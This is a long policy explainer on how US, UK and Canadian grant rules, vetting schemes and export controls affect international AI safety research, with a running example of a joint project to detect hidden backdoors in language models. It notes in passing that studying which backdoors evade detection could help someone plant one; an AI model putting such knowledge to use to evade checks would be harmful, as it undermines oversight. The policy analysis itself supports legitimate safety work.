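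The second is "country of particular concern". It resembles "country of concern", which the CHIPS and Science Act uses for the same four countries, but it is a separate term from US law on religious freedom. The State Department has applied it to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, among others, so the ban, read literally, would cover a federally funded AI project with a Saudi state university. OMB may not have intended this and could easily correct it in a final version.

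The third category covers any country "subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defense, or intelligence activities". The United States restricts arms sales or technology exports to many countries, so this could be by far the broadest of the three categories. Under the current wording, a university lawyer could defend a list of four countries or one of several dozen.

The definition of an entity is clearer, and for China it is very broad. It covers anything that a covered country owns or controls, or that acts on its behalf. It also covers organisations that agencies have listed under certain national security laws, and those affiliated with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services. Most Chinese universities are public, so Tsinghua and Peking, which are not on Canada's list, would be covered without any official having to name them.

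A privately owned Chinese AI company would fall outside the definition unless an agency had listed it, it had military or security ties, or it was acting for the state. Oddly, an American team might therefore find it easier to work with a private Chinese start-up that builds frontier models than with a philosopher at Peking University who writes about machine ethics.

The ban applies to partners and does not restrict researchers by nationality. A Chinese citizen who is a doctoral student or professor at an American university is not a foreign entity and could work on the grant.

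### What federal money could still touch

The ban would apply to money for research, technical assistance, travel or indirect costs. For example, a grant could not pay for a flight to Beijing for a joint workshop with a state university, even if the hosts paid for everything else.

The proposal bars the use of federal money for indirect costs "allocable to such collaborations". Indirect costs are shared expenses, such as buildings, electricity, libraries and administration, which a university recovers by adding a percentage to each grant. The Office of Management and Budget says it wants to stop institutions from getting round the ban through the way they divide up costs.

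It also states that recipients remain free to collaborate with anyone using non-federal funds. The two statements are hard to reconcile in practice. Suppose a foundation pays an American professor to test language models for deception with colleagues at Tsinghua. The professor's office, the building's network and the staff who manage the contract all depend partly on federal overhead payments. The university could charge the foundation its full share of those costs and keep records to prove it. But many foundations pay lower overhead rates than the government does, so a university might have to cover the difference from its own funds or turn the project down, and large institutions with good accountants would cope best.

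An agency could grant an exception if a federal statute expressly authorises the activity, or if the head of the agency or a delegate determines that the activity both poses no risk to national security and is in the national interest. The no-risk requirement is stricter than the proportionate approach in the G7's principles. Few people could honestly certify that joint work on the weaknesses of advanced AI models carries no risk, though a joint glossary of safety terms might meet the requirement.

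### Partners in friendly countries

A different part of the proposal, section 200.202(e), would affect researchers in Canada and the UK. It would generally limit federal research awards to organisations formed under American law. A foreign institution could receive an award directly only if a statute expressly allowed it or a senior political appointee found a "compelling interest".

Under the 2026 proposal, foreign institutions could not normally hold a grant, but they could still join as subrecipients or contractors of an American institution. A laboratory in Montreal, for example, could do part of the work for a university in Boston. Agencies would have to apply a "domestic-first framework" to these arrangements, and could include work abroad or by a foreign organisation only if they judged it justified and in the national interest.

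Under the proposal, agencies making that decision should consider whether the foreign part is necessary to the project, whether it offers expertise, data or facilities that the United States cannot reasonably supply, whether American science would benefit, and whether the foreign site is adequate for the work. A project that needs a telescope in Chile would pass easily. AI safety research depends less on fixed assets of that kind. Most of it needs people, computers and access to models, and the United States has plenty of all three. A British team would have to base its case on the skills of particular people, or on access to something that the British government had arranged.

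None of this requires anyone to suspect the foreign partner of anything, so it isn't a security test in the usual sense. OMB justifies it as a way to align research spending with national priorities. For AI safety work among allies, it could still matter more than the ban on covered partners, because far more federally funded projects include collaborators in London or Toronto than in Beijing.

### The NASA precedent

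OMB modelled the ban on the Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011 and has repeated in annual spending acts since. The amendment forbids NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to collaborate "bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company" unless a law specifically authorises the collaboration.

The proposal goes further than the Wolf Amendment, which binds a few agencies, concerns only China, and lets NASA join multilateral projects that include China. Section 200.220 would apply to federal grants generally, cover an uncertain number of countries, and include multilateral work. The inclusion of multilateral work matters most for AI safety, because much of the contact between American and Chinese scientists in that field takes place in large groups, such as the one that wrote the Singapore Consensus. An American academic could still join such a group,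 but might have to do so without federal travel money or grant-funded time if a covered entity was a partner.

NASA's experience also shows that people can apply a rule like this too broadly. In 2013, officials at a NASA research centre turned away Chinese scientists who wanted to attend a conference on planets outside the solar system. Wolf objected that his amendment did not cover individuals at a multinational meeting, and NASA reversed the decision. The law also allows some cooperation with China. In 2023, NASA used its certification procedure to let American researchers apply to study lunar samples that a Chinese spacecraft had brought back.

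### Reasons for the ban and objections to it

OMB's central argument is consistency. Congress has already decided that such collaboration is risky for some agencies, and one standard across government would reduce the risk for all of them. The underlying idea is sensible, because if the Defense Department refuses to fund work with a military-linked laboratory, the laboratory can look for an NSF-funded American partner and gain the same knowledge. Disclosure does not solve this problem, because a researcher can report a partnership honestly and still not know what the partner owes to its government.

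But the argument relies heavily on the Wolf Amendment. Congress has renewed that law for 15 years without extending it to the NSF or the National Institutes of Health, and one could just as easily infer that it did not want to. OMB cites no theft or covert transfer that the ban would have prevented in its explanation of the new section. It also does not discuss whether the amendment made NASA's technology any safer, which would have been the most useful evidence available. The ban also fits poorly with the 1985 directive on fundamental research, because it would be a regulation rather than a statute.

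Scientific societies have mostly criticized the rule for other reasons. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) objects that political appointees could override peer reviewers, that agencies could end grants when their priorities change, and that the rule would restrict how research reaches the public. On this last point, grants could no longer pay journals' publication fees without a statute or advance approval. AIBS adds that OMB admitted it could not quantify the costs of these changes. The appeal does not mention foreign collaboration. Sharper criticism of partner bans came from groups that responded to the NSF's own plan.

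The proposal drew almost half a million comments, and some opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). That is an extraordinary number of comments for a regulation about grant administration. But the comments reflect opposition to the proposal as a whole, and many of the people who wrote in may never have noticed section 200.220.

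### Where the proposal stands

In early August, Senate negotiators added a clause blocking the grant rule to a spending bill that would keep the government open, as Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reported. The House had passed its own version without the clause. The Senate approved the bill by 90 votes to 6, the House accepted it by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). These margins are weak evidence of members' views on the grant rule, since voting against the bill also meant risking a government shutdown.

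The clause, Section 157, prohibits OMB from issuing the rule or anything substantially similar until 11 December 2026, the day government funding runs out. In early December, Congress had not finished any of the regular annual funding bills, and another stopgap looked likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the administration had suggested an extension to 31 March, while some Democrats wanted one that ended in February. Whether the next bill will repeat Section 157 is undecided. If it does not, OMB will be free to finish the rule.

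The block also has a gap, because it names only OMB. AIBS warns that other agencies are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies. A coalition of research, university and local government organisations asked Congress in November to stop them. In Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026), budget policy expert Sam Berger argued more broadly for new "guardrails" on grants in the next spending bill.

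By contrast, the NSF has dropped its plan to align its grant conditions with the OMB proposal, van Deelen (2026) reported in mid-November in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. AIBS describes the change more narrowly, saying the NSF removed the provisions that rested solely on the OMB proposal. Restrictions with another legal basis could remain. These may include the NSF's July plan on blacklisted partners, because the blacklists do not depend on OMB. University researchers who want to work with Fudan or the Chinese Academy of Sciences on an NSF grant could therefore still face restrictions.

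### The SAFE Research Act

Moolenaar has also sought a stricter ban through legislation. His SAFE Research Act, which the House attached to its defence authorisation bill in 2025, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked in the previous five years with institutions tied to foreign adversaries. Writing joint papers and supervising students would have counted, as well as formal projects.

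The OMB proposal applies to work paid for with federal money, so a researcher could avoid it by paying for the foreign work from another source. The SAFE Research Act would have applied to researchers themselves, however the work was funded. A computer scientist who wrote a privately funded paper on AI safety with a covered Chinese university could have lost access to federal grants for unrelated work, even after ending the partnership. University groups and hundreds of academics opposed the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final defence act that December.

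The House is still considering the idea. Draft legislation from May 2026 on research and China uses existing government lists to identify risky partners, including the 1286 list and a list of Chinese semiconductor companies, which would at least let researchers check a partner in advance. No version appears to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress adopts this approach, each addition the Defense Department makes to the 1286 list could affect research well beyond defence.

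## How does the UK control research links with other countries?

The UK has no public list of forbidden universities and no ban like Canada's or the one proposed in the United States. The government advises universities about foreign partners and leaves most decisions to them. Separate laws apply in particular cases, such as when a foreign researcher needs a visa or a foreign investor buys into a university company. The UK has no special ban for AI either. At a parliamentary hearing on China in June 2026, Ben Moore, who spoke for universities, said that most decisions depend on the individual case, with no red lines around whole technologies such as AI (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

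Suppose a professor at a British university meets a colleague from a Chinese public university at a conference, and they decide to build a tool that finds hidden backdoors in language models. They want to fund the work with a British grant and have a Chinese doctoral student work on the tool in Britain. If it works, a Chinese company may want to license it or invest in a spin-out company that the university sets up to sell it.

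| Step | Who decides | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| The professor tells the university about the contact | The professor | Not by law, though the university may insist |
| The university checks the partner | The university | Not by law |
| The university asks the government for advice | The university | No |
| The team answers the funder's security questions | The funder | Only for that funder's money |
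| The student applies for security clearance | The Foreign Office | Yes |
| The university notifies the government of a licence | A minister, if the government reviews it | No, but ministers can intervene anyway |
| An investor notifies the government of a large stake in the spin-out | A minister | Yes, in listed areas of AI |

The team may also need an export licence before it sends controlled technology to China.

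### Advice before the project starts

The government gives its basic advice through a campaign called Trusted Research, which the protective security arm of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, launched in 2019. The NCSC, the national cyber security agency, describes it as guidance for researchers, university staff and funding organisations. A sister programme, Secure Innovation, is for technology start-ups. The CPNI, as MI5's protective security arm was then called, advised universities to take measures "proportionate to the risk" rather than avoid foreign partners, and pointed out that £1.39 billion of universities' £8.2 billion research income in 2017–18 came from abroad.

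Universities check their research partners themselves. Moore said they use specialist software and that some search the Chinese internet for a partner's military links. Most now have a risk group for China or for international work, which passes difficult cases to senior management. Managers weigh the scientific benefit against the chance of military use, theft of intellectual property, harm to individuals and conflict with the university's values. There is no common threshold for approval, so two universities could reach opposite decisions about the same laboratory.

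For the backdoor project, staff would want to know whether the Chinese laboratory does defence work, who pays for it and who else could use the results. The tool would help developers secure their models, but a study of which backdoors escape detection would also help someone plant one. A search that found no defence links would not rule them out. *One Network, Two Systems*, by UK-China Transparency (UKCT), a group that researches ties between the two countries, presents evidence that defence work and affiliations have disappeared from some academics' profiles in China.

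If the university is still unsure, it can ask the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), which the government set up in 2021 to advise on national security risks in international research. Researchers normally reach RCAT through a contact nominated by their institution, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* page.

Unlike the Canadian reviewers who can stop a grant, RCAT does not license projects, though it can suggest ways to reduce a risk or explain which laws apply. If it advises against the backdoor project, the university can still go ahead unless a law prevents it, although few universities would lightly ignore a government warning about a Chinese partner.

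RCAT is small for its job. Its March update, *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026), lists 19 staff, 13 of them advisers in five cities. Since March 2022, the team has dealt with more than 155 institutions and handled over 500 cases. AI is among the topics on which it gives the most advice. Moore called the team "a bit stretched". The update gives no deadline for RCAT's answers and no figures on how many projects changed or stopped because of its advice. It reports that institutions rated their research security as more mature in 2025 than in 2023. That is encouraging, but the institutions were assessing themselves, and the 2025 survey went only to those already in contact with RCAT.

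### Work that nobody has to report

The voluntary steps depend on the university knowing about a collaboration. If the professor and the Chinese colleague write a paper together without a grant, contract or visa, the university may hear about it only after publication. Christopher Smith, who spoke for the main public research funder at the June hearing, said institutions find it hardest to know who is talking to whom while an idea is still forming. The UK also has no national database of international research collaborations (Wonkhe, *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration*, 2026).

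Sam Dunning of UKCT told the same hearing that large programmes with the Chinese military as a partner, which Manchester and Imperial once had, no longer happen. But he also brought a list of recent papers on subjects such as coordinating drone swarms, each with one author at a British institution and another at a Chinese defence institution. University managers can stop these collaborations less easily than a contract worth millions, because academics can exchange drafts by email without anyone having to sign an agreement.

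Universities have responded with mandatory training, which Moore said is now part of monthly departmental meetings. Moore also said that senior academics who bring in large grants ask for real examples of harm. Universities can offer only anonymised, hypothetical American cases, because the government has not declassified British ones despite repeated requests. HEPI (2022), a higher education think tank, described a similar problem four years earlier, when universities had little usable intelligence about threats and the government had plenty but could not share it publicly.

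AI researchers may be especially hard to persuade to follow the government's guidance. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) describes a report led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The report found that awareness of security risks was uneven among academics and that they had few incentives to follow the guidance. It also described a tension between security and the pressure to publish. A researcher who waits two months for advice may see another team publish first, and gets no obvious credit for asking.

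Ignoring the advice can still have legal consequences in extreme cases. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person commits an offence if they materially assist a foreign intelligence service and ought reasonably to know that their conduct would do so. Wonkhe argues that anyone working with the support of one Chinese research funder now ought to know this about their work, because MI5 issued a public alert about the funder in September 2026.

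### The funder's conditions

If the professor applies for public money, the funder will make the first formal check on the project. This will probably be UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most government research grants. Applicants commonly have to state which countries their collaborators are in and whether the work falls into one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The government originally drew up this list for screening investments. UKRI can then ask how the applicants will manage the risks.

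Smith said these questions and procedures should catch problems when a team applies, during peer review or later as the project develops. The checks are part of the ordinary handling of a grant, so they have no separate timetable. If UKRI is not satisfied, it can withhold its money, but a university that found a private sponsor could continue. In its *Trusted research and innovation* guidance, UKRI also directs grant holders to legal requirements that apply whoever pays, including registration of certain activities that people carry out at the direction of a foreign power.

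Canada lists the Harbin Institute of Technology, but a British applicant could in principle name a collaborator from there and try to convince the university and UKRI that the risk was manageable. Under the British approach, they can consider that a project with a worrying institution may be harmless, and that a project with an institution no government has listed may be risky. But the applicant cannot know their decision in advance.

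### Clearance for students and researchers

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) is the firmest control on the backdoor project, because the Chinese doctoral student cannot start without a certificate if the subject requires one. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) decides whether to grant it. The scheme's purpose is counter-proliferation, or stopping the spread of dangerous weapons, according to an FCDO privacy notice (2020). It covers subjects that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them, or advanced conventional military technology. AI can be one of these subjects, as the MP Wendy Chamberlain told a debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026)).

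The university gives the student a subject code, which determines whether the course needs clearance. The student then submits a free application that describes the research and lists past study, jobs, publications, funding and two referees. Officials check these details against academic and official records. They refuse applications that contain false or unverifiable information, including anything invented by an AI tool.

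FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* guidance exempts citizens of 38 countries from needing a certificate, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and every EU member. Citizens of China, India, Israel and Brazil are not exempt. The scheme therefore filters people by nationality before any review of their record. A Canadian citizen who had spent ten years at a Chinese defence university would not need a certificate, while an Indian student who had never worked outside Delhi could need one to join the same AI project. Canada's grant policy instead considers current ties, regardless of citizenship.

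ATAS has two further gaps that matter for AI. It applies only to employers that also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students, so a London AI company without one could hire the same Chinese researcher with no ATAS check. It also exempts people who come to do paid research on a Global Talent visa, a route for leading researchers and other specialists. These people are likely to know more about advanced AI than a first-year doctoral student, though the government may have good reasons to make their entry easy.

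The FCDO tells applicants to allow at least 30 working days, longer for complex cases and possibly longer between April and August, and it offers no fast track. A minister had told Chamberlain that 30 working days was the standard time, but she reported delays of up to six months for people coming to the University of St Andrews, in her constituency. The Russell Group, which represents research-intensive universities, told her about similar delays elsewhere and said that researchers had gone to other countries and companies had withdrawn from projects.

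These are complaints made to an MP, so they leave out applications that went smoothly. A more useful figure from the debate is that about a tenth of the ATAS students at St Andrews had their start dates affected in the previous year. The university does not make a formal offer until the certificate arrives, and the student cannot apply for a visa without the offer. Even one missing person can hold up a whole grant. Moore described a company-sponsored project that depended on two Chinese doctoral students. The government took more than six months to decide whether the university could recruit them, and the sponsor withdrew.

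Based on his talks with government, Moore says applications are delayed because officials have too few scientific experts, so each application waits until one is free. If he is right, AI applications will be among the harder ones to speed up, because AI experts are in demand everywhere.

A student who is refused a certificate cannot do the research if their visa requires one. They must wait 90 days before applying again for the same course or research at the same institution, but can apply immediately for a different project or university. They can request an appeal by emailing the address that handles other enquiries. Chamberlain said she was not sure she had ever received a reply from that address, and that staff on the FCDO's helpline had not known what ATAS was.

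The certificate is also tied to one project. The student needs a new one if the course content or main supervisor changes, and an employed researcher needs one if the scope of the research changes. This rule suits a chemistry doctorate with a fixed plan better than AI safety work, where a new model can make a research question obsolete within months. If the student moved from detecting backdoors to testing whether models can write malware, the university would probably have to ask whether the old certificate still covered the work.

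### When a deal transfers AI assets

If a Chinese company wants the working backdoor tool, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 may apply. The act allows the government to examine a deal in which someone gains control of an organisation or an asset, including software, algorithms, designs and other intellectual property. An exclusive licence to the tool could count, and so could a research contract that gives a sponsor the right to use the university's existing code. An exchange of ideas that gives the partner no such rights would normally fall outside the act.

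A buyer must notify the government when it acquires more than 25% of the shares or votes in an organisation working in one of the 17 sensitive areas. The original regulations defined the AI area by purpose: identifying or tracking people, objects or events, advanced robotics, and cyber security. A spin-out that sells backdoor detection would probably meet the cyber security test, but one that studies whether chatbots flatter their users probably would not, even if its methods were just as advanced.

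Nobody has to notify the government about the sale or licensing of an asset on its own. But the government can call in such a deal for review, before or after completion, if it reasonably suspects a national security risk. Many universities would therefore notify voluntarily, to avoid losing a deal they had already signed. The government has the same power over deals involving organisations outside the 17 areas.

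A minister, advised by the Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office, decides whether the deal creates a risk to national security and which remedies are necessary and proportionate. The government has 30 working days from accepting a notification to clear the deal or call it in for a full review. The review can take up to 30 more working days, and the minister can extend it by another 45. The whole process can therefore take about five months, or longer if officials pause the timetable to request information or the parties agree to more time.

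The minister can approve the deal, attach conditions, block it or order the parties to undo it. If notification is compulsory and the buyer completes the deal without approval, the deal is void and the buyer risks a fine or prosecution. The parties can challenge a decision in court. The government first blocked a deal outright under the act in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

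Moore complained that some blocked research goes unused because no British investor steps in, and he wanted the government to consider funding it. He did not object to the refusals themselves. His argument has some force for safety tools, because if ministers consider a backdoor detector too valuable to send to China, British developers presumably have a use for it too.

### Slow answers and cautious universities

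The committee that heard Moore, Smith and Dunning, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *China and the UK economy* (2026) on 2 November. It found that the government had resumed close relations with China without publishing a strategy or turning its broad priorities into clear rules. On research, it concluded that the security system "lacks agility and speed" and that cautious universities are giving up "potentially valuable" collaborations as a result, as Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026) reported.

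A British university can lose a partner even if the government never refuses permission, which is a different problem from the one that critics of the American rules describe. If a university cannot find out who funds a Chinese laboratory, and the government would not answer until after the grant deadline, managers can protect themselves by rejecting the partnership. Moore told MPs that universities did not mind a refusal based on evidence, so long as it came quickly.

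How often this happens is unknown. Witnesses at the June hearing gave examples but did not count lost projects, and universities have an interest in describing a shortage of public money. Researchers at the University of Manchester have tried to study academics' behaviour more systematically. They used publication records to identify UK academics who work with foreign colleagues, then surveyed and interviewed them (*Building resilience in international research collaboration* project page). They found that tighter security measures can discourage collaboration (Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026)). A survey of this kind can show that academics feel deterred, but it is less suited to showing how many projects they dropped or whether those projects were safe.

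For research, the MPs mainly recommend giving the security system more resources, which they believe would let universities work with China without compromising national security. They also want stronger powers to continuously review foreign ownership in strategic sectors. They recommend that the government sort economic dealings with China into three groups: forbidden, permitted with safeguards, and open. The forbidden "red zone" would cover a few capabilities that Britain must keep for itself or develop with allies. The committee described this zone in terms of trade and investment, so putting AI in it would not automatically ban a joint paper on AI safety.

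Universities have been asking for dedicated funding for some time. The Russell Group (2024) proposed a research security fund, modelled on Canada's, to pay for specialist staff, better computer security and training. Moore estimated the cost at about £100 million over three or four years and said the funding had been transformative in Canada. Smith was less keen to copy Canada, whose universities differ in number and size from the UK's. He also warned that new regulation could worsen the delays everybody was complaining about.

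UKCT is more critical, calling the UK system advisory, fragmented and focused on individuals rather than institutions. It says other countries have imposed categorical restrictions on links with China's defence-linked universities. The criticism about focusing on individuals is fair for ATAS, which vets a student but not the laboratory at the other end of the project. It is less fair for university checks, which do look at institutions, although outsiders cannot easily see how well. "Categorical" also overstates Canada's policy, which applies only to federal grants.

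Smith favoured a selective approach. He told MPs that a complete ban on working with China would bring only loss, but that British science could cope with lists of preferred and excluded fields. He cited a recent meeting at which the two governments had identified areas for cooperation, and named health, climate change, planetary science and agricultural technology. He did not name AI safety, so a university would find the backdoor project harder to defend politically than one on crop disease.

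*How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (September 2026), from the foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, calls for "a more systemic approach". It starts from the premise that the openness British universities thrive on also exposes their knowledge, expertise and intellectual property to theft, unauthorised transfer and misuse by foreign states. The backdoor project shows why a system might help. The university examines the partner, UKRI the grant, the FCDO the student and the Cabinet Office the licence. Each could reasonably approve its own part, and no one has to consider what the Chinese side would gain from all four together.

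According to a December 2025 guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, ministers were preparing the UK's first Research Security Strategy, probably with a larger RCAT. Times Higher Education described the strategy as upcoming in late September 2026. Neither the strategy nor a formal reply to the MPs appears to have come out by early December 2026. Governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so the reply would be due in early January 2027.

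## When do export controls and limits on model access reach AI safety work?

Unlike grant conditions, export licence requirements apply to everyone, including AI companies and researchers without funding. Most AI safety work needs no licence in Canada, the United States or the United Kingdom, either because researchers publish it or because the control lists don't cover it. A team may need a licence if it privately shares knowledge about weapons or hacking. In June 2026, the US government also used export law to cut off foreign users of two commercial AI models.

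### List, end use, licence and penalty

An exporter first checks whether the item is on a control list. The American list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Canada's list comes under the Export and Import Permits Act, and Britain's under the Export Control Order 2008. The lists resemble one another because all three countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on which dual-use items to control. The list entry and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

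The lists also cover "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. Emailing that information or putting it in a shared folder can therefore be an export.

An item that isn't on a control list can still need a licence because of who will use it or what they will use it for. All three countries apply such a test to weapons of mass destruction. The UK's test also covers some military uses in countries under an arms embargo, including China. The American test is the broadest. It relies partly on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can't be sent almost anything the EAR covers without a licence. An American company could normally email private code that isn't on a control list to Tsinghua University without a licence, but not to the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List. A rule that would extend such restrictions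 to affiliates of organisations on the Entity List is on hold until 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Licence applicants describe the item, the recipient and the purpose, and officials can approve the export, attach conditions or refuse. A deliberate violation can carry up to 20 years in prison in the United States and up to ten in Canada or the UK.

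### Published work and basic research

Export controls in all three countries exempt information that is already public. A researcher in any of them could send a published paper on deception in language models to Harbin without an export licence, though the terms of a grant might still forbid working with Harbin on the next paper.

The exemptions differ for unpublished research. American law exempts the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions on doing so. Canada and the UK exempt "basic scientific research", meaning work that mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and has no specific practical goal. A mathematical theory of how neural networks learn would probably qualify in all three countries, but a lie detector for commercial chatbots would probably qualify only in the United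 States, if a university team meant to publish it. This difference matters only when an entry on a control list covers the work, and no entry covers most such detectors.

When an entry does apply, researchers may need an export licence to send a paper to a foreign journal. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain one before sending a paper on a modified bird flu virus to an American journal. A court agreed in 2013 that the work was not basic scientific research, but an appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. The case arose under an EU regulation that then also applied in Britain, and Britain kept the regulation's exemptions after leaving the EU. American export rules are more lenient on this point because they treat a manuscript as published once its author submits it to a journal for open publication.

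The American exemption has two limits that matter for AI safety. A university team loses it if it signs a contract that lets an AI company veto publication, although a short review to remove the company's secrets is allowed. The exemption also doesn't cover everything used in the research. If a company lends a university its closed weights for an interpretability study, the weights are not exempt, even though the findings may be.

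### Foreign colleagues in the same laboratory

Under the US deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A US company with secret designs for an advanced AI chip might therefore need a licence to show them to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, but not to an American colleague.

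The security reason for the rule is that people can take knowledge back to their home countries. The main objection is that citizenship is a crude guide to what someone will do with that knowledge. The rule treats an engineer who grew up in China and became Canadian last year as Canadian, and one who left China at ten but never changed citizenship as Chinese. It affects university safety groups less than companies, because most university work is fundamental research.

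Canada and the UK have no general equivalent. Canadian law controls technology transferred out of Canada, so a professor in Toronto can explain a listed technology to a foreign student in person, but may need a permit to email the same explanation after the student has returned to their home country. A separate Canadian programme vets people who handle certain military goods. The UK controls a transfer within its borders only when the person making it knows, or the government has told them, that the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad. The UK relies more on the ATAS clearance that some foreign students need before they arrive.

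### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the US export control list in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, a scale that only the largest training runs approached at the time.

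The entry had large exceptions. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. More closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export weights without an individual licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

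According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule as a whole was meant to keep adversaries from getting the inputs they need to build advanced AI. Model weights are an obvious target for such a control, because whoever receives them gets the finished model without paying to train it. But the rule also set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, and companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which BIS called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

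The entry for model weights formally remained on the US control list for another 18 months, until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of December 2026, the United States has no such entry, and neither Canada nor the UK appears to have one.

Some controls do apply to weights, however. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology under the EAR. An American company would still need a licence to send private weights to an organisation on the Entity List, and might need one to send them elsewhere for a weapons-related use. American controls also continue to apply after an item is exported, so a London laboratory that received a US company's weights could need both American and British permission to pass them on.

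The November rule tightened a different control, on computing power. Companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries had been able to rent advanced American chips in third countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now requires exporters to get a licence to supply such chips to a data centre if they know the centre will give those companies a significant volume of computing power. BIS fears that the companies could train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Morrison Foerster objects that BIS also made "contestable" claims about the legality of past arrangements, which leaves data centre owners unsure about deals they have already made.

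This rule should rarely affect joint safety experiments. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. An interpretability study using a few dozen H100s would be far below that, unless the same data centre was already supplying a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

### Six things a safety project might share

Suppose a team has a method for detecting when a language model conceals dangerous knowledge, and wants to share parts of the project with a civilian partner abroad. The partner is not on a sanctions or export blacklist and has no weapons-related purpose. The table covers only export law.

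| What the team shares | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published paper | No licence | No permit | No licence |
| Open code | No licence, though some encryption code requires a notice | No permit | No licence |
| An unpublished method | No licence if it comes from fundamental research; otherwise depends on the list | No permit if it is basic research or unlisted | No licence if it is basic research or unlisted |
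| A private test set of dangerous questions | Usually no licence for questions alone; possibly one for detailed answers | Usually no permit for questions alone; possibly one for detailed answers | Usually no licence for questions alone; possibly one for detailed answers |
| Closed model weights | No list entry since November 2026, but the government can require a licence by letter | No apparent list entry; the end-use test still applies | No apparent list entry; the end-use test still applies |
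| Remote access to a closed model | Not normally an export, but the government restricted it by letter in June 2026 | Probably not a transfer of the model | Probably not a transfer of the model |

The test set is the hardest case, because evaluators need an answer key to judge whether the model got a question right. A question such as "How would someone make this virus spread more easily?" reveals little, but a good answer key may contain information necessary to produce a listed pathogen. Malware tests raise the same problem. The Wassenaar countries control some tools and technical knowledge for building software that breaks into computers, with exceptions for people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. A test of whether a model can write such software could include listed material if it came with working solutions.

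A team that handles a hazardous test set responsibly may face legal work that careless publication would avoid, at least under American rules. Once a test set is lawfully public, anyone can download it without a licence, however hazardous it is. If the team keeps it private and sends it to one trusted evaluator abroad, the exemption for public information does not apply. A licence exemption for vetted safety evaluators would fix this, but none of the three countries seems to have one.

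The distinction between sharing weights and giving remote access is also not always clear. A chatbot user sees only the model's answers, but an interpretability researcher may also need to see its internal activity, and could do so remotely without downloading the weights. Detailed internal data might reveal how the model works in a way that chat does not. Regulators have published little to help companies decide how much internal access amounts to a release, so a cautious company would probably offer less.

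BIS long treated ordinary remote access as outside the EAR. It concluded in 2009 that this applied to providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. It also repeatedly advised that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and says that the November rule narrows BIS's position without entirely reversing it. An order in June 2026 had already put that position in doubt for advanced AI models.

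### The order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable was open to the public with safeguards, while Mythos went to a smaller group with some safeguards removed. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because that was the quickest way to be sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

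Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which is a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare points out that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but this one restricted the use of a service.

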